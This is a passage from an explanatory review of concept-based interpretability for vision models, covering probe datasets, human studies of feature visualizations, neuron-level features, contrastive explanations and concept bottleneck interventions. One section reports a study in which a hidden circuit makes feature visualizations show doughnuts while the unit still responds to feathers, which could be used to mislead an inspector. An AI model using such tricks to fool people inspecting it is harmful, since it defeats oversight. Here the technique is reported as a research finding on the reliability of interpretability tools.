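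- A simple model predicted the network's output from the labelled objects. With ADE20k, it explained "hockey arena" by a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, it used "plaything" and "road".

The contents of the collections probably account for much of this. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" was part of the explanation of "corn field" only with Pascal. A unit could also respond to both pool tables and horses, so that each name covers only part of what it responds to, but units usually scored too low on the name from the other collection for NetDissect to count it as a match.

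Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This should show more accurately how the model behaves on familiar images, but it doesn't show what the units do on unfamiliar ones.

Their second test examined whether the concepts were easier for a network to learn than the scenes they were used to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the bathtub first and infers the bathroom from it, which is implausible if bathtubs are harder to learn than bathrooms. The researchers trained simple classifiers for each concept on the features of a standard image network and compared them with the scene classifier. They used a score based on precision, adjusted so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

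The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that mattered most in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Each of the ten scenes the researchers picked at random had at least one concept in its explanation that was harder to learn than the scene itself.

For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The attribute median is far below the 97% attribute accuracy of Koh and colleagues' own model. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which is calculated as if every attribute appeared in one image in 200, whereas accuracy includes attributes correctly marked absent. Koh and colleagues also trained their whole network on the attributes, while these classifiers used fixed features. The test is a good reason to doubt explanations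 built from hard concepts, but it doesn't show which concepts the scene network uses.

In the third test, the researchers showed ten photographs to each of 125 crowd workers. Some participants got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present in each photograph. The interface used these marks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the scene with the highest score served as the prediction of the network's output. Others saw ten example images for each scene and chose a scene directly. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

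| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Network's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not asked | 60.0% |

Plain examples were almost as useful as lists of concepts and took less time. The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points).

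Participants then saw how many of the network's predictions an explanation using 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would match, and chose the version they preferred. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that people can use at most about 32 concepts, fewer than the 112 in the bird model or the more than 1,000 available to NetDissect.

The figure of 32 is based mostly on this stated preference. Recognition was already worse at 16 concepts than at 8, and nobody tested it above 32, so the results show a gradual decline but no particular limit. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might put up with a longer list.

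### Photographs and synthetic images

Synthetic images seem to have an advantage over photographs. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show the rest of the face too, so they can't show which of the two a unit's activation depends on. An image made to maximise that activation should contain only the features it depends on.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared how well natural images and feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit of an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Ten participants saw images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

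Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 73% of the time after seeing a single strongly activating photograph and 65% after seeing a single strongly activating synthetic image. Specialists did no better than laypeople. The task may favour photographs because the new images were photographs too, but such a classifier usually processes photographs anyway.

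Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which synthetic images should do better. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked crowd workers which version would activate the unit more. Anyone who knew exactly what activates the unit should have been able to tell.

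People who had seen synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who had seen photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mix of photographs and synthetic images, and 60% for those who had seen no examples. The synthetic images had no clear advantage, and none of the examples helped much. People may do fairly well without examples because they can guess that covering the main object makes a difference.

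Synthetic images are also easy to falsify. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues took a unit that responds to feathers and added a small circuit to the network. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic images that are still being generated, with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the feather unit's response if the input is a photograph and a doughnut unit's response if it is synthetic. Anyone who visualises the altered unit sees doughnuts, although it still responds to feathers in photographs. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

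A second method gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same synthetic image without changing any predictions. A company could use tricks like these to mislead an inspector. Real photographs are not a complete safeguard, because work by Nanfack and colleagues, cited by Geirhos and colleagues, also manipulated the strongest natural examples.

Networks that haven't been tampered with have a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared a network's activations for synthetic images of a class with its activations for photographs of that class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of cats were as different from those for a synthetic "cat" as from those for photographs of other things, such as flowers or pizzas. Activations for photographs and synthetic images of the same class became more similar only in later layers. So in most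 layers, a synthetic image doesn't show how the network processes photographs.

### Below the strongest examples

The human experiments so far used test images that activate a unit either very strongly or hardly at all. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine models and more than 130,000 responses. People chose correctly about 80% of the time after seeing photographs, and did worse after seeing synthetic images in every model where the researchers compared the two. Larger and more accurate models were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier.

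They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. The reference images were still the most extreme ones, but the test images came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. The units people had understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder version. This is probably the most direct evidence that a unit's strongest examples teach people little about its other examples.

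This would matter less if most of a unit's effect on the network came from the images that activate it most strongly. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the units of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to zero one at a time in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They measured the change in the network's accuracy and error for every test image, then calculated what share of a unit's total effect came from those images.

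The top 15 images, which are all that one popular naming method uses, accounted for only 0.258% of the effect on average, though that is about nine times what 15 random images would contribute. The top 100 images accounted for 1.5%, the top tenth for 31% and the top half for 77%.

The examples that activate a unit weakly can also be of a different kind from those that activate it strongly. One unit in ResNet-50 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A person who saw only its top images would call it a snow unit and miss its response to dog-like animals.

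Weaker examples can also reveal faults. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, position predicted the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images that most strongly activated the "square" output were all large squares, and their positions had no obvious pattern.

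The researchers then picked six images at random from around the point where the output changes from positive to negative. Three were not squares but were on the left, the side the network had learned to associate with squares. The example is small, and O'Mahony and colleagues knew what to look for because they had introduced the bias themselves. But it makes sense that a shortcut would be easier to see near this point. A large, clear square activates the output strongly wherever it is, so position makes a visible difference mainly when the shape is less clear.

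### Written descriptions

A written description is easier to use than a set of images, but writing it can introduce errors. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) measured how faithful such descriptions are. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 some images that activate a feature and some that don't, and asked it to describe the concept. In a separate step, they gave GPT-4.1 the description and new images and asked it which images matched. They then compared its answers with the feature's actual activations.

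This test uses the description to predict the feature, rather than the feature to predict the description, so precision and recall swap but F1 stays the same. With the best settings, F1 was about 0.67 for features from computer-generated faces and 0.70 for features from each of the tissue-slide and satellite image sets, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For concepts from the face images with known true labels, the generated descriptions scored 0.85 to 0.88, almost the same as the true labels. This suggests that the method can find a good description when the feature matches a concept people have a word for.

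On faces, images from the top tenth or fifth of the activations gave the best descriptions. On the real images, the most extreme examples gave worse descriptions than a random selection from the upper half or so. F1 was 0.64 versus 0.70 on tissue slides and 0.65 versus 0.71 on satellite images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the most extreme real images are often oddities. For example, a feature for "hypochromasia" (unusually weak staining) may be most active on slides with no tissue.

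These scores may be somewhat too high, for two reasons. First, the test sets contained equal numbers of active and inactive images, whereas most features are active on only a small part of a collection. If real matches were rare, as in the toy example with fewer purple images, the same rate of false matches would make a description look worse. Second, GPT-4.1 judged descriptions it had written itself. Oikarinen and Weng warn against this because a writer and a judge that misunderstand a word in the same way will agree with each other. However, GPT-4.1 gave similar scores to descriptions written by a different model, Qwen3-VL.

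A unit's description can combine several concepts. Oikarinen and Weng use a weighted sum, fitted to the unit's whole range of activations. One of their descriptions begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To test the descriptions, they used them to predict a unit's activations on new images, then replaced the real activations with the predictions. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high on this test as those from earlier methods. However, a person has to interpret up to ten concepts and their weights for every unit.

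### Neurons with one main job

All of this would be simpler if each unit represented one concept. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because many believed that single neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts. Several findings from 2026 cast doubt on that belief.

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. They then used neurons directly to trace which parts of a language model produce a given output. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so one neuron can have two jobs, one for each sign. Anthropic researchers reported in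 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These findings don't directly contradict the BERT experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 numbers that represent a whole sentence at the end of BERT's computation. Arora and colleagues studied units inside the layers that do part of the processing. It is quite possible that the inner units are tidy and the final summary mixes their results together.

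If most neurons have one main function, people can examine them without training a second network, and the explanation will describe the original model instead of an approximate reconstruction. They would still have to identify that function. A neuron with a single function can have low precision or recall for the name somebody gives it, and its top examples can suggest too narrow a name. The Anthropic finding is also consistent with a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions, so a search of one kind of text might find only one of them.

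### How far examples reach

Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from extreme examples alone. Suppose a person knows which images activate a unit most and least, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. If they guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min) / 2, for any other image, they will never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min) / 2. No other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and activations for which the method is wrong by at least that much.

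The theorem is about guarantees, and people in the experiments often did much better than guessing because units in real networks usually respond similarly to similar images. More examples help for the same reason, but each one shows the unit's response to only one input. How well people can predict its response to new inputs depends on how closely those inputs resemble the ones in the collection.

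In the toy example, someone who has checked all 1,000 images knows exactly how well "purple" fits the feature in that collection. If the collection is a fair sample of the photographs the model will process, the figures should be roughly right for those too. Otherwise, the feature may behave like neuron 221, whose theme changed from songs to dates when the researchers searched a different kind of text.

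Even a perfect score wouldn't show which rule the feature follows, because another description may fit the same images as "purple". It also wouldn't show whether the label predictor uses the feature. Testing that requires changing the feature's value and watching the output.

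## Why this concept and not that one?

A person may have seen many examples of "hooked beak" and still wonder why the model put a particular bird under that concept rather than "straight beak". Such a question contrasts a fact, which is what the model did, with a foil, which is the alternative the person has in mind. In "Why is this object green rather than purple?", "green" is the fact and "purple" is the foil.

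### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton gave an influential account of these questions in 1990. According to *Why this and not that?* (2025), a paper on the logic of contrastive explanations, he argued that an answer should contrast the causes of the fact with the absence of corresponding causes of the foil. For example, a spout can explain why something is a teapot rather than a vase, even though a spout alone doesn't make a teapot. The answer stays short because it leaves out whatever teapots and vases share, such as being hollow.

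Miller (2018) brought this idea to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He surveyed philosophy and social science and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and rarely expect a complete list of causes. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), he distinguished counterfactual questions ("Why P rather than Q?"), where Q did not happen, from bi-factual questions ("Why P but Q?"), where both happened, in different situations.

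The two questions need different answers, as the toy colour block shows. Green is at (1, 0) and purple is at (0, 1), and the object at (0.6, 0.5) counted as green because green was nearer.

- "Why is this object green rather than purple?" Its first number, 0.6, is closer to green's 1 than to purple's 0. Its second number, 0.5, is halfway between the two and favours neither. The answer is the first number.
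- "Why is this object green but that one, at (0.6, 0.9), purple?" The first numbers are identical, so they can't explain the difference. The answer is the second number.

Miller also gave a formal definition, which *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) restates and corrects. The answer to a counterfactual question is a pair of values for the same variable. The actual value must have helped cause the fact, and the other would have helped cause the foil if things had been different. In the toy example, the pair could be 0.6 and 0.4 for the first number, since 0.4 would make the object purple.

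McAreavey and Liu repaired Miller's account because it built on an older definition of explanation that sometimes fails. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire. If a person considers every combination of events possible, the older definition gives no explanation of a fire, even though "lightning" is an obvious one. McAreavey and Liu replaced that definition with two newer ones and kept the rest of the account.

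### Two sets of examples

The weakest kind of answer is to show examples of both concepts, which *Neural Concept Binder* presents as a way to answer "Why not ...?" questions. The person asked why one particular object has H5 rather than H1. In Miller's terms, the two sets of examples answer a different, bi-factual question. They may help to explain why the objects in one set have H5 and those in the other have H1.

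Even for the bi-factual question, the person has to work out the difference. Suppose the photographs under "hooked beak" mostly show green parrots in trees, and those under "straight beak" mostly show brown ducks on water. The sets differ in beak, colour and background. The model could be using any one of these or any combination, and all seven possibilities fit the photographs equally well.

More photographs help only if they separate features that have so far appeared together, such as a green parrot on water instead of in a tree. Comparing the two sets is still useful for finding what the difference might be and for seeing that some explanations are unlikely. If half the birds in each set are flying, for instance, flight alone probably doesn't separate the concepts. To find out which of the remaining differences the model uses, someone has to change one while keeping the others fixed,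 or look at the model's calculation.

### Near misses

A near miss is an example that falls outside a concept because it lacks only a few of the necessary properties. The term comes from Patrick Winston's work on machine learning in the 1970s. Showing the person a near miss leaves them with fewer differences to choose from. They might see the parrot next to a similar green bird with a straight beak in a similar tree, instead of two mixed sets of birds.

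Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, automated the search for such pairs. They took VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 622 photographs of teapots and 636 of vases. To explain why the network called an image a teapot, their method works as follows:

1. It compares the network's internal representation of the image with those of all correctly classified vases and picks the most similar vase.
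2. For both images, it calculates how much each of 512 units in one layer contributed to the prediction. Each unit counts as a concept.
3. It removes the concepts that both images share.
4. It lists the rest in a sentence: the image is a teapot instead of a vase because it contains some concepts and does not contain others. A person or a program can give the units names.

The researchers then asked how long these explanations were and whether altering the images changed their length. They sorted each image's concepts by contribution and divided them into four groups, each responsible for a quarter of the total contribution. They tried turning 615 teapot images and 328 vase images upside down, rotating them by 10 degrees and adding random noise. In the table, a p-value below 0.05 means that the length changed by more than chance would easily explain.

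| Concepts in the explanation | Median length | Upside down | Rotated by 10° | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | about 17 | p = 0.078 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Second quarter | about 40 | p = 0.056 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Third quarter | 78 | p = 0.084 | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| Weakest quarter | about 100 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.74 | p < 0.001 |

Kaidashova and colleagues conclude that highly relevant concepts give shorter explanations. This result comes largely from how they formed the groups, because a few strong concepts can make up a quarter of the total relevance, while it takes many weak ones to do the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment with lists of concepts suggests that even the shortest explanations are long for a person to use.

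The robustness results are harder to interpret. Noise made explanations shorter according to the paper's results section, but longer according to its discussion. The results section also describes the change for the strongest concepts under the 10-degree rotation as not significant, although the p-value in the paper's table rounds to zero. Even an unchanged length would be weak evidence of stability, since an upside-down teapot could produce 17 completely different concepts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check which concepts changed.

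The method compares the image with a closely related one and lists only units that contributed to the predictions, but it doesn't test whether any listed concept was decisive. Without the "spout" unit, the network might still have recognised the teapot by its handle.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

A stronger answer describes the smallest change that would have produced the foil. For the toy object at (0.6, 0.5), the nearest point equally far from green and purple is (0.55, 0.55), and moving the object any further in that direction makes it purple. *Why this and not that?* expresses this kind of answer as the smallest combination of three parts: what stays the same, what is true now, and what would have to be true instead.

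Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels, invisible to people, are often enough to flip a network's output, but they don't explain it. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a model that changes the concepts instead. In the paper's example, a knee x-ray shows a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the model grades the arthritis as 2. When a user asks why the grade is not 1, the model returns a new list of concepts that includes the bone spurs but not the narrow joint space. Removing only the bone spurs would leave the grade at 2.

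An extra part of the model produces the new list. It learns to make lists that lead to the requested grade and stay close to the original concepts. Dominici and colleagues report that training this part together with the rest makes the model rely on fewer concepts. This simplifies the explanations, but they then describe a different model from the one that training without the extra part would have produced.

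Some methods look for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, without specifying the alternative. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction when removing only part of the set would not. For some photographs of ships, one such set was "bay" and "countryside", which a method that tested concepts one at a time would have missed.

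Checking a set of concepts normally requires testing every combination of them. Canizales and colleagues need only one test, with all the concepts removed, because they assume that putting a concept back never moves the prediction away from the original one. Their answers also depend on removing a concept without affecting the others, but in practice removing one can weaken others. Their method accepts a change to any other prediction, so it explains "why a ship?" better than "why a ship rather than a lorry?".

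### Drawing the alternative

A picture of the changed object can be easier to understand than a list of concepts. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) generate such pictures with a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. Their model contains a layer of labelled concepts, such as "smiling". They add noise to a photograph of a face, switch "smiling" from 0 to 1 and let the model remove the noise again. At each step, a mask allows changes in the regions that matter for the concept and pulls the rest back towards the original.

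On a collection of celebrity photographs, a separate classifier detected the new smile in 97.9% of the new method's pictures, compared with 99.8% of an earlier method's. The new method changed the pixels 31% less on average. A face detector failed on 2.4% of the new method's pictures and 3.8% of the earlier method's.

The method was much less successful at adding a beard to a woman. The classifier detected the change in only 1.3% of these pictures, compared with 74.8% for the earlier method. Bearded women are very rare in the training photographs, and the model had learned which attributes go together. When the researchers switched a woman to "male", the model removed her makeup but left her long hair, because those photographs include men with long hair.

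Oueslati and colleagues see this as an advantage because the pictures stay realistic, but it is also a serious limitation for contrastive questions. If the picture for "male" has a different face and no makeup, the person again has to guess which difference matters. To separate two concepts that usually occur together, people need to see one without the other, and this method rarely produces such pictures.

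### Splitting up the margin

The most direct answer comes from the calculation that decided the case. The margin is the amount by which the fact beat the foil. In the toy example, the squared distances are easy to split because each is a sum over the two coordinates:

- to green: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41
- to purple: (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61

Green wins by 0.20, and the whole gap comes from the first coordinate, which contributes 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, while the second contributes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. This is only an illustration, since Neural Concept Binder does not report such a breakdown.

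The second coordinate matters even though its contribution is zero. If it rose from 0.5 to just over 0.6, the object would become purple, and the smallest change found earlier also moves both coordinates by the same amount. The person can use the breakdown to see what favours green at present and the smallest change to see what would overturn the decision, but can't learn from either what the first coordinate means. In a real model, someone would have to find that out, perhaps by looking at objects that differ only in that coordinate.

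The closest published method explains choices between classes instead of between concepts. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) automatically extract ten concepts for each class from the second-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. To explain why the model calls a dog a beagle rather than an English foxhound, they subtract the foxhound score from the beagle score and divide the difference among the beagle concepts. To divide it, they raise all the concepts gradually from zero to their actual values and add up how much each one changes the difference along the way. A concept with a positive total supports "beagle", and one with a negative total supports "foxhound".

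One of the ten concepts strongly supported "foxhound", although it came from images of beagles. Another was important for recognising beagles in general but did little to separate them from foxhounds. Several raised both scores, presumably because they stood for features that hounds share, and their effects partly cancelled out. An ordinary list of the most important beagle concepts would not have shown any of this.

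To test the method, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing random concepts did. For concepts that favoured the foil, their ranking also worked clearly better than one based on general importance. The ten concepts reproduce the network's activations only roughly, so the researchers advise caution about the exact size of a concept's score, though the order and signs seem more reliable.

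The result also depends on the starting point. In the toy example, starting the procedure from (0, 0) would give +1.2 for the first coordinate and −1.0 for the second. These add up to 0.20, the same total as the first breakdown, which gave 0.20 and 0. The two breakdowns differ because the first uses 0.5 as the neutral value instead of 0. A person who sees only one of them could easily take it for the only possible answer.

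A similar method exists for programs that guess a person's goal from their actions. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) answers "why not that goal?" with the action that counts most against it. According to the paper, this isn't enough on its own, so the program also works out what the person would have done at that point if they had been pursuing that goal.

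### A different foil needs a different answer

Suppose the toy colour block also has a concept "blue" at (1, 1.2). The squared distance from the object to blue is 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65, which is 0.24 more than the squared distance to green. This difference comes entirely from the second coordinate, whereas the first coordinate made the object green rather than purple. The answer to "Why is it green?" therefore depends on the alternative colour.

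Real networks behave similarly, at least for foils that resemble the fact. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) drew heat maps for questions such as "Why a bull mastiff, rather than a boxer?". They calculated how the network would have to change to give the other answer, then highlighted the parts of the image most involved in that change. For the boxer, a similar breed of dog, the map highlighted the snout. For most of the other 999 classes, including golf balls and minibuses, the maps were nearly the same and highlighted the dog's face, so a distant foil adds little to a plain "why?".

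In another example, more of the beagle concepts clearly supported "beagle" when the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback than when it was a foxhound. The network confuses beagles with ridgebacks less often than with foxhounds. Visser and colleagues suggest that it may mix up beagles and foxhounds because few concepts distinguish them.

People also seem to want different answers when a question names an alternative. In *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models*, Akula, Todorovic and colleagues (2019) asked students to choose the right kind of explanation for questions about videos. For "Why does the model think the person is sitting?", 46% chose an explanation from the surrounding scene and 23% chose the model's detection score. When the question said "sitting and not standing", 35% chose the scene and 37% chose the score. Most of the published percentages are multiples of one twenty-sixth,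 so there were probably only about 26 answers to each type of question.

### When nobody states the foil

People often leave out the foil, which is the alternative they have in mind. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly said it was because that was where the money was. The questioner meant "rather than not robbing them", but Sutton answered as if the foil were "rather than other places". "Why is this object purple?" can be misread in the same way, since the person asking may have expected blue or may not see any purple.

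*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the Sutton story to introduce an experiment on how people fill in the missing foil. The experiment used 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room that also has air conditioning, and somebody asks why. There were 200 participants in four groups. One group chose what the questioner meant from three options, such as "rather than turning on the air conditioning". The other three groups read the same stories and judged the alternatives in different ways.

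The choice of foil correlated most strongly with what people thought could have happened instead, once they knew the outcome (0.82). It correlated less strongly with which alternative was most similar to the actual event (0.62) and with what people had expected beforehand (0.58). People apparently use the event itself as a clue. Once they know Sally opened the window, they can tell she wanted cooler air, and the air conditioning becomes the natural alternative.

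Four language models did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B chose the foil that people chose most often in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from guessing. The models' choices were also inconsistent with their own judgements of what could have happened instead. Those judgements predicted the choices less well than assuming that all three options were equally likely.

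The results may underestimate what current systems can do, because the models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared. The stories were also about human actions, and nobody knows whether people choose foils for a model's concepts in the same way.

A program that inspects concepts could choose the foil itself, most simply by taking the second-nearest concept. But this resembles judging by similarity, which was a much weaker guide to what people meant than their sense of what could have happened instead. That sense depends on what the person knows, and the model's distances contain no information about that. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they talk to chatbots. This is easy with a fixed set of concepts, because the program can list them and let the person pick one.

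## What changes when a concept is changed?

Examples and contrasts can suggest what a concept stands for. To find out whether the model uses it, a person has to change it and watch the output. In a concept bottleneck model, they replace the value of one concept with a new value v, leave the other values alone and run the label predictor f again:

- before: y = f(c₁, …, c_j, …, c_k)
- after: y′ = f(c₁, …, v, …, c_k)

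Researchers call a change to concept j an intervention. It produces a new prediction without rerunning the part of the model that processes the image. In the Neural Concept Binder, changing a concept produces a redrawn picture instead.

People change a concept's value either to correct an error or to probe the model. The toy bird model gave a photograph of a parrot 0.9 for "hooked beak" and 0.2 for "webbed feet". Parrots don't have webbed feet, so changing 0.2 to 0 is a correction. It raises the parrot score from 3.1 to 3.5 and lowers the duck score from −0.4 to −1. Changing "hooked beak" to 0, which made the model predict a duck, is a probe, because the person knows the new value is false and wants to see how much the prediction depends on that concept. A correction should improve the prediction or leave it unchanged, but a wrong answer after a probe may only show that the model uses the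 concept sensibly.

Changing a concept in a model doesn't change anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model can use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, so correcting a wrong value for swelling can improve the prediction. But reducing the swelling in the patient's knee wouldn't improve the arthritis.

### The first results

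In 2020, Koh and colleagues replaced a model's predicted concept values with the dataset's labels to simulate corrections from an expert who never makes mistakes. On knee x-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the predicted grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

For bird photographs, the researchers corrected related attributes together, since someone who sees that a wing is black also knows that it isn't red. They skipped any part of the bird that wasn't visible. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups of attributes. This result is optimistic because all birds of a species share the same labels, so every correction gives the model information about the correct species.

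Training affects how the model responds to corrections. If f learns from the true concept labels, it trains on the kind of values a person will later supply, whereas if it learns from the model's own concept predictions, those values differ from what it was trained on. On the x-rays, a model whose f had learned from true labels was slightly worse than the others before any corrections and better once all ten concepts were correct. Another model, trained mainly to predict the grade, had concept values that matched the labels poorly, and correcting them slightly increased its error.

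Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer also made corrections less useful, although accuracy before corrections was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. We therefore cannot predict how a model will respond to corrections from its accuracy on concepts and grades alone.

### When a concept's value carries something extra

A common explanation for corrections that fail is leakage, where a concept's representation holds information beyond the concept itself. Its definition uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. C_i is the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i is the model's representation of it, and Y is the correct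 answer to the task:

- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j). The representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than the true label does.
- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y). The representation reveals more about the answer than the true label does.

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of parrots and hawks, all with hooked beaks. The true label "hooked beak" is always 1, so it provides 0 bits about the species. If the model's hooked-beak unit returns 0.9 for every parrot and 0.8 for every hawk, it provides 1 bit, and the label predictor can separate the species perfectly using a score meant to describe beaks. If a person then corrects a hawk's score from 0.8 to 1, the score no longer identifies the bird as a hawk, and the model may mistake it for a parrot.

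Many researchers have concluded that leakage spoils interventions and that models should have as little of it as possible. They also object that leakage hides part of the model's reasoning and makes it easier for the label predictor to rely on coincidences in the training data.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence for this view. The researchers trained several kinds of concept bottleneck model with an extra penalty on the information that concepts retain about the image. In one kind, the penalty reduced a standard leakage score on the bird data from 4.69 to about 2. With the penalty, this kind of model became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. Without it, accuracy dipped partway through.

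Galliamov and colleagues blame leakage for the dips, which is plausible, but their training changed other things too. They also found that the concepts of ordinary bottleneck models retained less information about the image than those of penalised ones, which is the opposite of what the penalty should achieve. They think the ordinary models had discarded both useful and useless information.

### The case for some leakage

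Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models often need leakage because their concept sets are incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". A concept set is complete if the image X provides almost no further information about the answer Y once the concepts C are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Real concept sets are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and people don't know in advance which concepts a task will require.

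Keeping a strict bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of species correctly. A hybrid model reached 73.3% with the same 22 concepts plus a residual, a set of 500 extra units that could carry any useful information from the image.

Leakage is harmless, or "benign", only if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation consists of a part C̄_i, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual part R_i, which it leaves unchanged. R is all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

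- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains everything in the image that helps with the task and is missing from the concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ). The part that people overwrite contributes as much to the answer as the true concept would. If the residual also contained the state of the beak, overwriting "hooked beak" would add little.

To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, L_int, which is the model's average error on the task when every concept has its true value. Under idealised assumptions, minimising L_int is provably equivalent to maximising sufficiency. There is only an informal argument that it encourages localisation, based on the premises that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that reading a concept from where interventions put it is simpler than encoding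 it again elsewhere.

The experiments support the practical part of this argument. Large hybrid models trained without L_int barely responded to corrections, but those trained with a strong L_int term became substantially more accurate as they received more true concept values. Their concept predictions were about as good as the strict model's.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five strongest weights for each species in the strict model and the hybrid. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, nearly as many as between two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. This suggests that the hybrid uses the named concepts similarly, but it doesn't measure the combined effect of the 500 other units, which must be considerable given how much more accurate the hybrid is.

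### A correction that does more damage than the error

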